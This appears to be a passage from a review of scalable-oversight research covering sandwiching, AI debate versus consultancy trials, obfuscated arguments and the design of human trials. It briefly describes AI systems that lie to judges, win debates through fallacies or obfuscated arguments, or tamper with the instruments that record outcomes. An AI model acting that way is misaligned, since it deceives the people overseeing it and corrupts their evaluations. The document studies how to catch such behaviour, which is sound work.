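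Leike also said that evaluators need to know something about the field. In a preliminary experiment by his team, people who couldn't code used assistance to look for problems in code, but they didn't know how to ask the right questions. This makes participants hard to choose, since they must know enough to use the model but not so much that they don't need it. Researchers could recruit people with different amounts of knowledge and measure how little is enough for each method.

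Another response is to let the system ask the questions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, did this for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. Their system splits the project into small decisions. For each one, it asks the user to pick from a few options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses these answers to inform later questions, then writes the specification.

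Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 specifications that language models had written from real websites. Another model played the user, who had the full specification but opened with a vague request, such as for a recipe-sharing site. A third model counted how many of the original requirements appeared in the result. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the system met 67.0% of requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary chat and 48.1% for a coding tool that asked no questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it met 61.8%, only two points more than the coding tool, and an ordinary chat did worse than no conversation.

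With GPT-5, the study reports a gain of 16.7 points over ordinary chat, but this does not fit its more detailed results. The specifications had five parts, and the largest gain on any one part was 12.8 points. If both methods faced the same requirements, the overall gain can't exceed that figure. A simple average of the five gains is about 10 points. The simulated user also already knew all the requirements and only needed to express them, whereas the non-coders in Leike's experiment lacked the necessary knowledge, so closed questions may help them much less.

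Another objection is cost, which Leike raised about alignment researchers in particular, who are few and whose time is expensive. For questions with fixed answers, experts may not be the main expense, because they have to check each question only once. In the second trial by Recchia and colleagues, the non-experts earned $840 each for completing all the questions, or about $89,000 in total before bonuses. For open-ended work, however, if non-experts get a new piece of medical advice from the model, a clinician has to read it, and has to do so again after every revision of the method. Researchers can avoid this expense by using multiple-choice questions, but Cotra had proposed sandwiching for tasks like advice and translation because they have no simple answer key.

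Leike's deepest objection was that alignment research, the task he most wanted to supervise, has no answers that everyone trusts. Researchers in the field disagree about so much that he would not know whose labels to use, so he preferred planted flaws.

An early critic of Cotra's proposal worried that projects with weak checks would produce the most impressive demonstrations and attract the most money, because training on people's ratings favours work that looks good to them. The critic considered sandwiching an exception, provided that no data from the experts was ever used in training, and Cotra agreed with that condition. But the critic expected researchers to avoid the hard part of the problem. Business owners have hired lawyers for centuries, yet owners who know no law still can't reliably tell a good contract from a bad one.

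Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem and that nobody knew how hard it was. Another participant suggested that the owner could do well after studying the relevant law for a year, and that AI assistance might one day provide the same benefit without the delay. The results so far support the critic on simple methods, since 20 minutes of research did not make people better than the model at law or medicine. Neither trial tested methods that also train the model, so the results provide little evidence about those.

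The critic's worry also applies to the outer loop. If researchers try 30 methods and keep the one whose medical advice clinicians rate highest, they may choose a method that is merely good at impressing clinicians. They can reduce this risk by testing the chosen method once in another field, such as law, where they made no adjustments.

### When experts are no longer better than the model

Sandwiching needs experts who are clearly more reliable than the model. In 2022 they were easy to find, because the best model result on MMLU was 24 points below the estimate for experts. Models now match or beat specialists on many such question sets. Suppose a model and a panel of clinicians are each right on 90% of two-option questions and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the clinicians are right half the time, so researchers can't use the clinicians' answers to tell where the model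 went wrong.

Better models also make it harder for people to contribute. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. People and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Researchers can still run the experiment if something other than superior expertise makes the reference answers trustworthy. One option is to withhold information or time. In the QuALITY experiment, the "experts" were ordinary readers who had read the whole story, and Zhou and colleagues' judge had a specification that the model under test never saw. Researchers can make such a handicap as large as they like, however capable the model is. But a method that saves people reading may not help people who lack the necessary concepts. A hurried reader still understands every sentence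 of the story, whereas a patient may not understand the terms in a diagnosis even with unlimited time.

Researchers can also use questions whose answers become known later. Cotra suggested comparing a share-picking model trained on people's judgements with one trained on how prices moved over the following year. In medicine, a later operation or laboratory test might confirm a diagnosis. Waiting for outcomes takes time, and outcomes are noisy, since a patient can recover after bad advice. Cotra considered outcomes acceptable for checking a method during research but dangerous as the main way of training very capable systems, which might learn to interfere with the instruments that record the outcomes.

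Software can check some kinds of work. Programs can be run against tests, as in the CriticGPT study, and a proof assistant can verify each step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. Researchers could show non-experts such a proof with one step broken and be certain that it fails. These checks don't cover whether a program does what its user wanted, which is what Zhou and colleagues had to measure.

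Even when no specialist knows the full answer to a question, several may each know part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking narrow specialists only which options are definitely wrong. A cardiologist might rule out a heart condition without being able to say what the patient has. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the specialist ruled out the option it picked. If specialists rule out the model's answer on 8% of all questions, the model must be wrong on about 24%, so researchers can estimate its accuracy at 76% without knowing any of the correct answers.

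The paper tests the idea on finance and medical benchmarks. The simple calculation works only if specialists rule out options at random, but real specialists would rule out options within their own field. If the model's mistakes are mostly in areas that no available specialist covers, the estimate will be too high.

For models that surpass every expert, Cotra suggested giving experts and non-experts the same assistance and having each group train a copy of the model. If the assistance makes up for the non-experts' lack of expertise, the two copies should behave alike. A difference would show that the non-experts were still missing something. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the copies would also behave alike if both groups had accepted the model's answers without question. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in the answers and checking whether either group noticed.

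## Debate and other forms of assistance compared

In most of the sandwiching experiments, people either chatted with a model or worked without one. To find out whether another kind of help would work better, researchers have to give evaluators different kinds of help on the same questions and compare their accuracy. They have done this most often with debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so training models to win should discourage such claims, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

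### Texts that the judge cannot read

The usual test uses the long science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the text. Nobody can know the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge. The researchers have an answer key because earlier readers who took their time agreed on the answers.

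In a typical question from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the judge has to say whether an alien ship wants to deliver its human captives unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The debater arguing for bounty hunters quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and claims that this is typical of bounty hunters. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes a line in which the masters want to question and examine the captives.

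The main alternative to debate in these trials is consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the answer at random, so it is right about half the time, and the judge doesn't know whether it is right.

### Debates that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with one to three quotations per argument. They then recruited 194 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them 90 seconds per question. The judges could search the story during that time, so only the time limit kept them from reading all of it.

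On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, people were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. The three arms ranked in the same order on the other two groups of questions. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Without the quotations-only arm, debate would have appeared to raise accuracy by almost four points.

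The arguments for the two answers contained no rebuttals, so Parrish and colleagues next added a round of them. They selected the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and allowed five minutes per judgement. With the arguments and rebuttals, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and quotations, the figures were 74.8% and 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, judges abstained more both with and without the arguments, and the arguments still made no significant difference.

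### Debate against consultancy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely and used people as debaters, to stand in for more capable future models. Their 19 participants, who included 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software certified as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The score was

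score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who gives the right answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gives it 90% scores about −0.25, and one who gives it 10% scores about −3.4. The formula therefore rewards honest probabilities and heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, but it is too narrow because the same few people took part repeatedly. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 in consultancies.

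Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it lied so clumsily that judges in consultancies were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their evidence for this is weak, because neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from the corresponding result with human experts.

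In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy chose the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and the same total word limit. Twenty-one judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. If about half of the judgements came from each, a simple interval for the difference is 5 to 15 percentage points. In a separate experiment on 24 other questions, people who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

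Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of skill. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were two weaker models. Using language models as judges allowed the researchers to compare many more debaters. These judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. An oversight method that gets worse as models become more persuasive will fail when people need it most. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

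### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views, whereas judges of an unfamiliar story start with none. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued in both arms and could cite scientific sources. Each arm had 448 sessions, and judges answered before and after each one.

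Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. A simple interval for the final difference of 10 points runs from about 4 to 16, but it again ignores that the same people took part more than once. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but under 5 for sceptics, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance. Among people with mainstream beliefs, the judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

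Debate also improved judges' confidence ratings, though not by enough to make them very useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

Two studies from October 2026 test people with newer AI debaters or deliberate tricks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in front of non-experts, with no text hidden. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate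 and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant.

Some of the 16-point rise could reflect confusion rather than better judgment, because the debate group started below chance. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate arm and 80 in the consultancy arm, which gives a simple interval of about 48% to 68% for the final debate accuracy. The final difference between the arms is 9 points, with an interval of about −6 to 24. The study weakly supports the earlier results and suggests that debate helps far less when judges have no genuine quotations to rely on.

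*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win with rhetorical tricks. Models debated which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions, and 369 people each judged one debate without having read the story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or anchoring (fixing an idea in the judge's mind early on). Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The study is too small to show which trick worked.

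This result probably overstates the danger for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon, and debate relies on such rebuttals. The study did not test consultancy, where the same tricks might have had a larger effect.

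### What debate is compared with

| Study | Comparison arm | Accuracy in comparison arm | Accuracy with debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story for 90 seconds | 68.0% | 71.7% | +4 |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story for 90 seconds, with quotations | 73.3% | 71.7% | −2 |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Story for five minutes, with quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% | −3 |
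| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Consultancy | 74% | 84% | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | 78% | 88% | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | No help, on other questions | 60% | 88% | +28 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% | +10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Same judges before the debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +7 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% | +9 |
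| Carro and colleagues | Same judges before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16 |

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared debate with. In Parrish and colleagues' study, people judging without debate could search the story and had the writers' best quotations, which left little for the arguments to add. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had only the question and two answers. Consultancy can be an even weaker baseline than no help, because half of the consultants are trying to mislead the judge.

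Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways: the judge hears only one side, and nobody rebuts it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a model as judge, separated the two by adding a condition in which each answer had its own consultant. On hard questions, debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9 points but this stronger version by less than 4, so a good part of debate's advantage there came from the judge hearing both sides.

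Nobody who consults an AI system assigns it an answer by coin toss. In ordinary use, the system gives whichever answer it is inclined to give. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites, discusses letting an untrusted model choose in this way. None of the human trials in the table has such an arm, but the results from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it did not. If the adviser is right a share q of the time, and judges react to it as they did in the trial, then

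accuracy = 0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

Judges are right about 60% of the time when their adviser is right half the time, as in the trial. They do as well as with debate when the adviser is right 70% of the time. When it is right 90% of the time, they reach 79% accuracy, 9 percentage points better than with debate. Judges who copied this last adviser's answers would be right 90% of the time. Debate could therefore make people less accurate than just asking a model that usually gives honest and correct answers.

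The argument for the harsher comparison is that oversight has to work when a model is dishonest. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. If a model might lie on the questions that matter, debate's 70% accuracy should be compared with the 37% accuracy with an adviser arguing for the wrong answer, and that is a large improvement. Debate protects against such lies only if the debater assigned the correct answer tries to win. Khan and colleagues caution that their models were already inclined towards honesty and that deceptive ones might behave differently.

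### Quotations, turns and skill

Genuine quotations probably explain more of the remaining differences than the number of turns does. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and kept the arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges were more accurate with only the quotations than with both. Parrish and colleagues found the same ranking with human judges. A dishonest debater can use arguments to explain evidence away, but any certified quotation they use must at least come from the text.

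The evidence on whether more rounds of debate help judges is mixed. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie. But adding rebuttals did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. Another round is useful if it brings new evidence, but much less useful if it repeats an argument.

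Debaters' skill also seems to matter. When debates led to the wrong answer, the most common fault was that the honest debater had missed or not used a decisive passage. This happened in 46% of those debates in the study by Michael and colleagues and 67% in the one by Khan and colleagues. More skilled debaters would make this mistake less often, but their opponents would also become better at misleading people, so the net effect has to be measured.

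### Obfuscated arguments

In all the story experiments, an honest debater who knows the text well can usually find a sentence that settles the question. In a 2020 post, Beth Barnes described a harder case, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake, even though the opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false.

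Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bank would survive a recession. One says it would and presents a financial model with 100 assumptions, one of which is badly wrong. The opponent knows that several similar banks have failed but cannot tell which assumption is wrong. If it challenges one at random, it will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose the exchange. It could instead argue that the model probably contains a mistake somewhere, because if each assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. But this objection applies equally to an honest model with 100 sound assumptions. A judge who accepts it must therefore reject every long argument, but can be led to a false conclusion by dismissing it.

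The experiments reveal little about this problem. Of the human debates that judges got wrong, only 4% in Michael and colleagues' trial and 9% in Khan and colleagues' were hard for an attentive judge to follow, so confusion caused few of the errors. But the researchers chose the questions because careful readers could answer them, and a 150-word turn is too short to set out 100 assumptions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for any judge, and that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies. They hope judges facing such arguments would at least remain unsure, but the judges in their trial were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% certain.

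Researchers could test the objection more directly by planting a flaw in a long technical argument and telling the honest debater that the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is. Sound arguments of the same length would serve as controls. If judges' accuracy fell towards 50% as the arguments got longer, because honest debaters could no longer find the flaw, the problem would be real for those debaters. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate meant to reduce the problem, as Carro and colleagues note, but the trials described here all used ordinary debate.

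### Choosing a method to develop

For questions about a document that the evaluator has no time to read, the results support working on finding evidence before working on arguing. A model that picks out the most telling passages for each answer takes fewer resources than a debate and is harder to abuse. In the trials that tested quotations alone, they did at least as well as quotations with arguments. A team that wants to develop debate should therefore include a quotations-only arm in its trials. If debate does not beat that arm, the arguments are not yet worth the judges' time.

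Adding judges may help as much as changing the assistance. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's answers to the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Combining answers this way also raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' trial, to 65%, but having the judges discuss the debate did not. Consultancy improved with more judges but remained less accurate than debate. Since several judges take several times as much human time as one, a fair comparison gives each method the same total human time.

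There is much less evidence from human trials on questions with no source to quote, such as whether a research plan is sound. Carro and colleagues' debates came closest to this situation, and their individual judges did only a little better than chance. Before adopting debate for such tasks, a team could run a small trial in which the opponent can answer rhetorical tricks and participants in one arm simply ask the model for its answer.

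## How large and how careful a human trial must be

Even a well-designed trial can miss a useful form of assistance if too few people take part. The debate trials had between about 20 and 500 participants, and simple margins of error around their comparisons with consultancy were about 5 to 15 points. A team testing whether a new kind of critique adds 5 points of accuracy needs more precision than most of these trials had, and should work out how many participants that requires before recruiting.

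### The number of judgements

Power is the probability that a trial will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If accuracy is p₁ without assistance and p₂ with it, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

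independent judgements. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This is the yes-or-no version of the general formula in *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials*. For a rise from 60% to 65%, the part in square brackets is 0.4675 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,470. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, detecting half the gain takes about four times as many judgements.

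Twenty judgements from one person tell researchers less than one judgement each from 20 people, because a skilled evaluator tends to be right repeatedly. Researchers therefore multiply n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per evaluator. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ, the intracluster correlation, as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are evaluators. At 60% accuracy, a ρ of 0.05 means that evaluators' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If each evaluator makes 20 judgements, the design effect is 1.95, and each arm needs about 2,860 judgements, or 144 evaluators.

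| Accuracy with assistance (60% without) | Independent judgements per arm | Judgements per arm at 20 per evaluator | Evaluators per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 9,330 | 18,200 | 910 |
| 65% | 1,470 | 2,860 | 144 |
| 70% | 354 | 690 | 35 |
| 80% | 79 | 153 | 8 |

The last row is optimistic, because the formula is unreliable with so few evaluators. If the team expects a tenth of evaluators to drop out, it should divide the number by 0.9, which raises 144 to 160.

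Asking each person for more judgements helps only up to a point. To detect the 5-point rise with 100 judgements each, a team would still need 88 evaluators per arm, and it would need at least 74 however many judgements each person gave. The simple design effect applies to yes-or-no outcomes when everyone gives the same number of judgements, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, which also describes versions for unequal numbers. A team rarely knows ρ in advance, so it has to estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier trial.

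Answers also cluster by question. Using the same questions in both arms prevents one arm from getting easier ones. But if debate helps on some questions and not on others, the 47 questions in Khan and colleagues' trial are a small sample for predicting debate's effect on new questions.

### Randomising people or answers

A team can assign each person to one arm, or it can randomise whether a person gets assistance on each answer. Randomising answers compares people with themselves, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If everyone in the worked example gave ten answers with assistance and ten without, about 140 people would be enough in total, compared with 288 in two separate arms. This assumes that assistance helps everyone equally and that using it for one answer does not affect the next.

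People often change as they use a tool, an effect called carry-over. They may come to trust the tool too much, grow tired of its warnings, or learn when it is right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

Suppose an assistant adds 10 points of accuracy at first, but people check its output less carefully over time, and the gain shrinks by one point for every ten assisted answers. After 100 answers with constant assistance, the gain is gone. After 100 answers in a trial that assists a random half of them, people have had only about 50 assisted answers, so the measured gain would still be about 5 points. Wang and Baiocchi prove that randomising each decision gives a biased estimate of the effect of constant assistance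 whenever outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing long-time users with people who have just gained assistance shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it shows whether assistance has changed people's unaided skill. For the same number of people, the design estimates the overall effect less precisely, so with few evaluators it may be better to keep each person in one arm throughout. Their analysis covers tools that recommend a single decision, and critiques and chats only partly fit that description.

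Randomising the order of the two conditions is better than giving everyone the same order. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, everyone worked with the model first and alone afterwards. Practice would have raised their unassisted scores and fatigue would have lowered them, and the researchers could not separate either effect from that of the model.

### Blinding, time limits and pay

Participants will know that they are using an AI assistant, and those who expect it to help may try harder or trust it more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control arm the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, so that at least the rest of the interface is the same.

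Scorers can be blind to which arm of a trial each result came from. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped 153 novices complete laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Two couriers who took no part in scoring collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before assessing them. A trial of oversight could likewise remove all mention of assistance from evaluators' written complaints before experts judge whether the complaints are valid.

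Time limits can affect how much assistance appears to help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to decide whether a court case met each of several legal requirements, and the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. If assisted participants finished more often, some of the difference between the arms could come from speed instead of better judgement. Each person reviewed 12 cases and each arm produced 204 evaluations, which implies 17 people per arm. With the same ρ of 0.05 and 60% unaided accuracy, a trial of this size could reliably detect only gains of about 16 percentage points or more.

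That trial paid participants with $100 gift cards. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, paid by the hour. Neither form of payment rewards accuracy, whereas real reviewers may have a strong reason to be careful. A bonus for correct answers helps, but it also gives people in the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. The fact-checking study trained participants with a tutorial and a quiz, and warned assisted participants that the AI's information could be misleading. Training and warnings can change how much people rely on an assistant, so a trial comparing two forms of assistance should give equivalent instructions for both.

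### Fixing the outcome in advance

In the invented trial with planted flaws, detection rose while d-prime fell. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could report either a success or a failure. Pre-registration prevents this by having researchers publish their main outcome and planned analysis, with a date, before they collect data.

Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If assistance does nothing and a team tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level, it has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each outcome must be significant at the 1% level. Detecting the 5-point gain at that level takes about 50% more judgements. A team can avoid this increase by naming one main outcome and treating the others as exploratory.

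A single average can also hide opposite effects. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, stated separate hypotheses for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Its analysis also accounted for repeated answers from the same participant, as any trial with clustered judgements must.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whom to exclude from the analysis. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of everyone assigned to the AI arm succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control arm (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second comparison looks stronger but is less trustworthy, because the people who gave up may differ between the arms. Intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone as assigned, keeps the balance that randomisation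 created. Hong and colleagues also tested three other tasks, and neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks.

### Problems that practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance. They had approached 53. Each interview lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two researchers independently labelled the themes in every transcript. The interviewees described ten kinds of problem and proposed remedies, including these:

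| Problem | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The trial does not answer the question behind the decision | Consult the people who will use the result beforehand |
| The tasks cover only part of real work | Share libraries of tasks and measure partial progress |
| It is unclear what the control arm should have | State which existing tools the AI would replace |
| Suitable participants are rare or expensive | Study products as companies release them in stages |
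| Participants differ in skill with AI | Measure skill, provide training and balance the arms |
| The model changes during the trial | Get access to a fixed version |
| Control participants use AI or learn from those who do | Separate the arms and block AI websites |
| Expectations about AI affect performance | Keep those who score and analyse results blind |
| Published reports leave out the methods | Give trusted readers access to sensitive details |
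| Results are hard to compare over time | Agree on common baselines |

These are reports from experience, and Paskov and colleagues did not test whether the remedies work. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. The studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. A two-arm trial of that size has about 55 people per arm. Detecting the 5-point rise in the worked example requires at least 74 per arm, however many judgements each person gives.

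### Changing models and controls who use AI

Unlike a drug, an AI model may change during a trial, because the company can update it without telling the researchers. One interviewee found that the same model had begun refusing more requests. If an update reaches all assisted participants at once, the comparison is still fair, but the system being tested has changed. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the trial no longer tests a single treatment. Hong and colleagues deliberately added new models on days 28 and 35, so their result describes access to the best available models over that summer. Researchers testing written critiques can avoid the problem by generating them all before the trial, but those testing a live chat need a fixed version of the model.

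Control participants can often get AI assistance too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, points out that they might use a chatbot after hours and that search engines now include AI-generated content. Suppose assistance raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, but a fifth of the control arm secretly gets the same benefit. Control accuracy rises to 61%, the measured gain shrinks to 4 points, and the trial needs over 50% more judgements to detect it.

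Removing the people who cheated can introduce bias, because they may have been struggling more than the others. Researchers can keep the intention-to-treat result and also divide it by the difference in AI use between the arms. In this example, 4 / (1 − 0.2) recovers the 5 points if assistance helped the secret users as much as everyone else. Researchers can also prevent some cheating. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked AI tools, and only four of the 76 control participants reported using AI.

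Other people refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 57 software developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). It considers the data unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Recruiting more developers would have narrowed the intervals, but the held-back tasks would still have been missing. In a trial of oversight, researchers can avoid this particular problem by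 choosing the answers that participants judge.

Evaluators' skill with AI also varies. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to arms, yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. To keep the arms comparable, researchers can measure skill beforehand and randomise beginners and experienced users separately. Detecting a difference in benefit between the two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size. A trial with beginners cannot show how well people will use the assistant after a year of practice, which a developer may need to know before a release.

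### The case for clinical-trial standards

Medicine has faced many of these problems for decades, and its researchers use CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, and SPIRIT, a similar one for trial plans. Both have extensions for AI that cover details such as the version of the algorithm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that AI research needs comparable rules because inconsistent methods make results hard to trust or combine. It notes that large replication efforts in psychology reproduced fewer than half of published findings. Its 33 guidelines also draw on economics, psychology and software engineering.

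The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. In the worked example, this raises the requirement from 144 to 243 evaluators per arm. The stricter threshold makes sense for a published claim that others will rely on, but a false positive does less harm when a developer is choosing between two critique tools, because the team can test again and change its mind. Reporting the model version, the exclusions and the planned outcome takes little effort for either kind of trial. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves AI research, and the existing medical checklists are mostly written for treatments that stay fixed.

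### An unclear result and evidence of no effect

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the main sequence of tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. Only five of 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) and four of 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) succeeded. The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is not evidence that the models were useless.

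To show that assistance has no worthwhile effect, researchers must first decide how large a gain would matter. Suppose a team would adopt an assistant only if it added at least 5 points, and a trial finds a gain of 1 point. With 20 evaluators per arm giving 20 judgements each, the 95% interval runs from about −8.5 to 10.5 points, so the assistant could still be well worth having. With 150 evaluators per arm, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5, all below the 5-point threshold, so the team can reasonably drop the assistant. Equivalence testing formally checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. A non-significant result alone, like that of CriticGPT's test of human accuracy, does not rule out such effects.

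### What a small trial can detect

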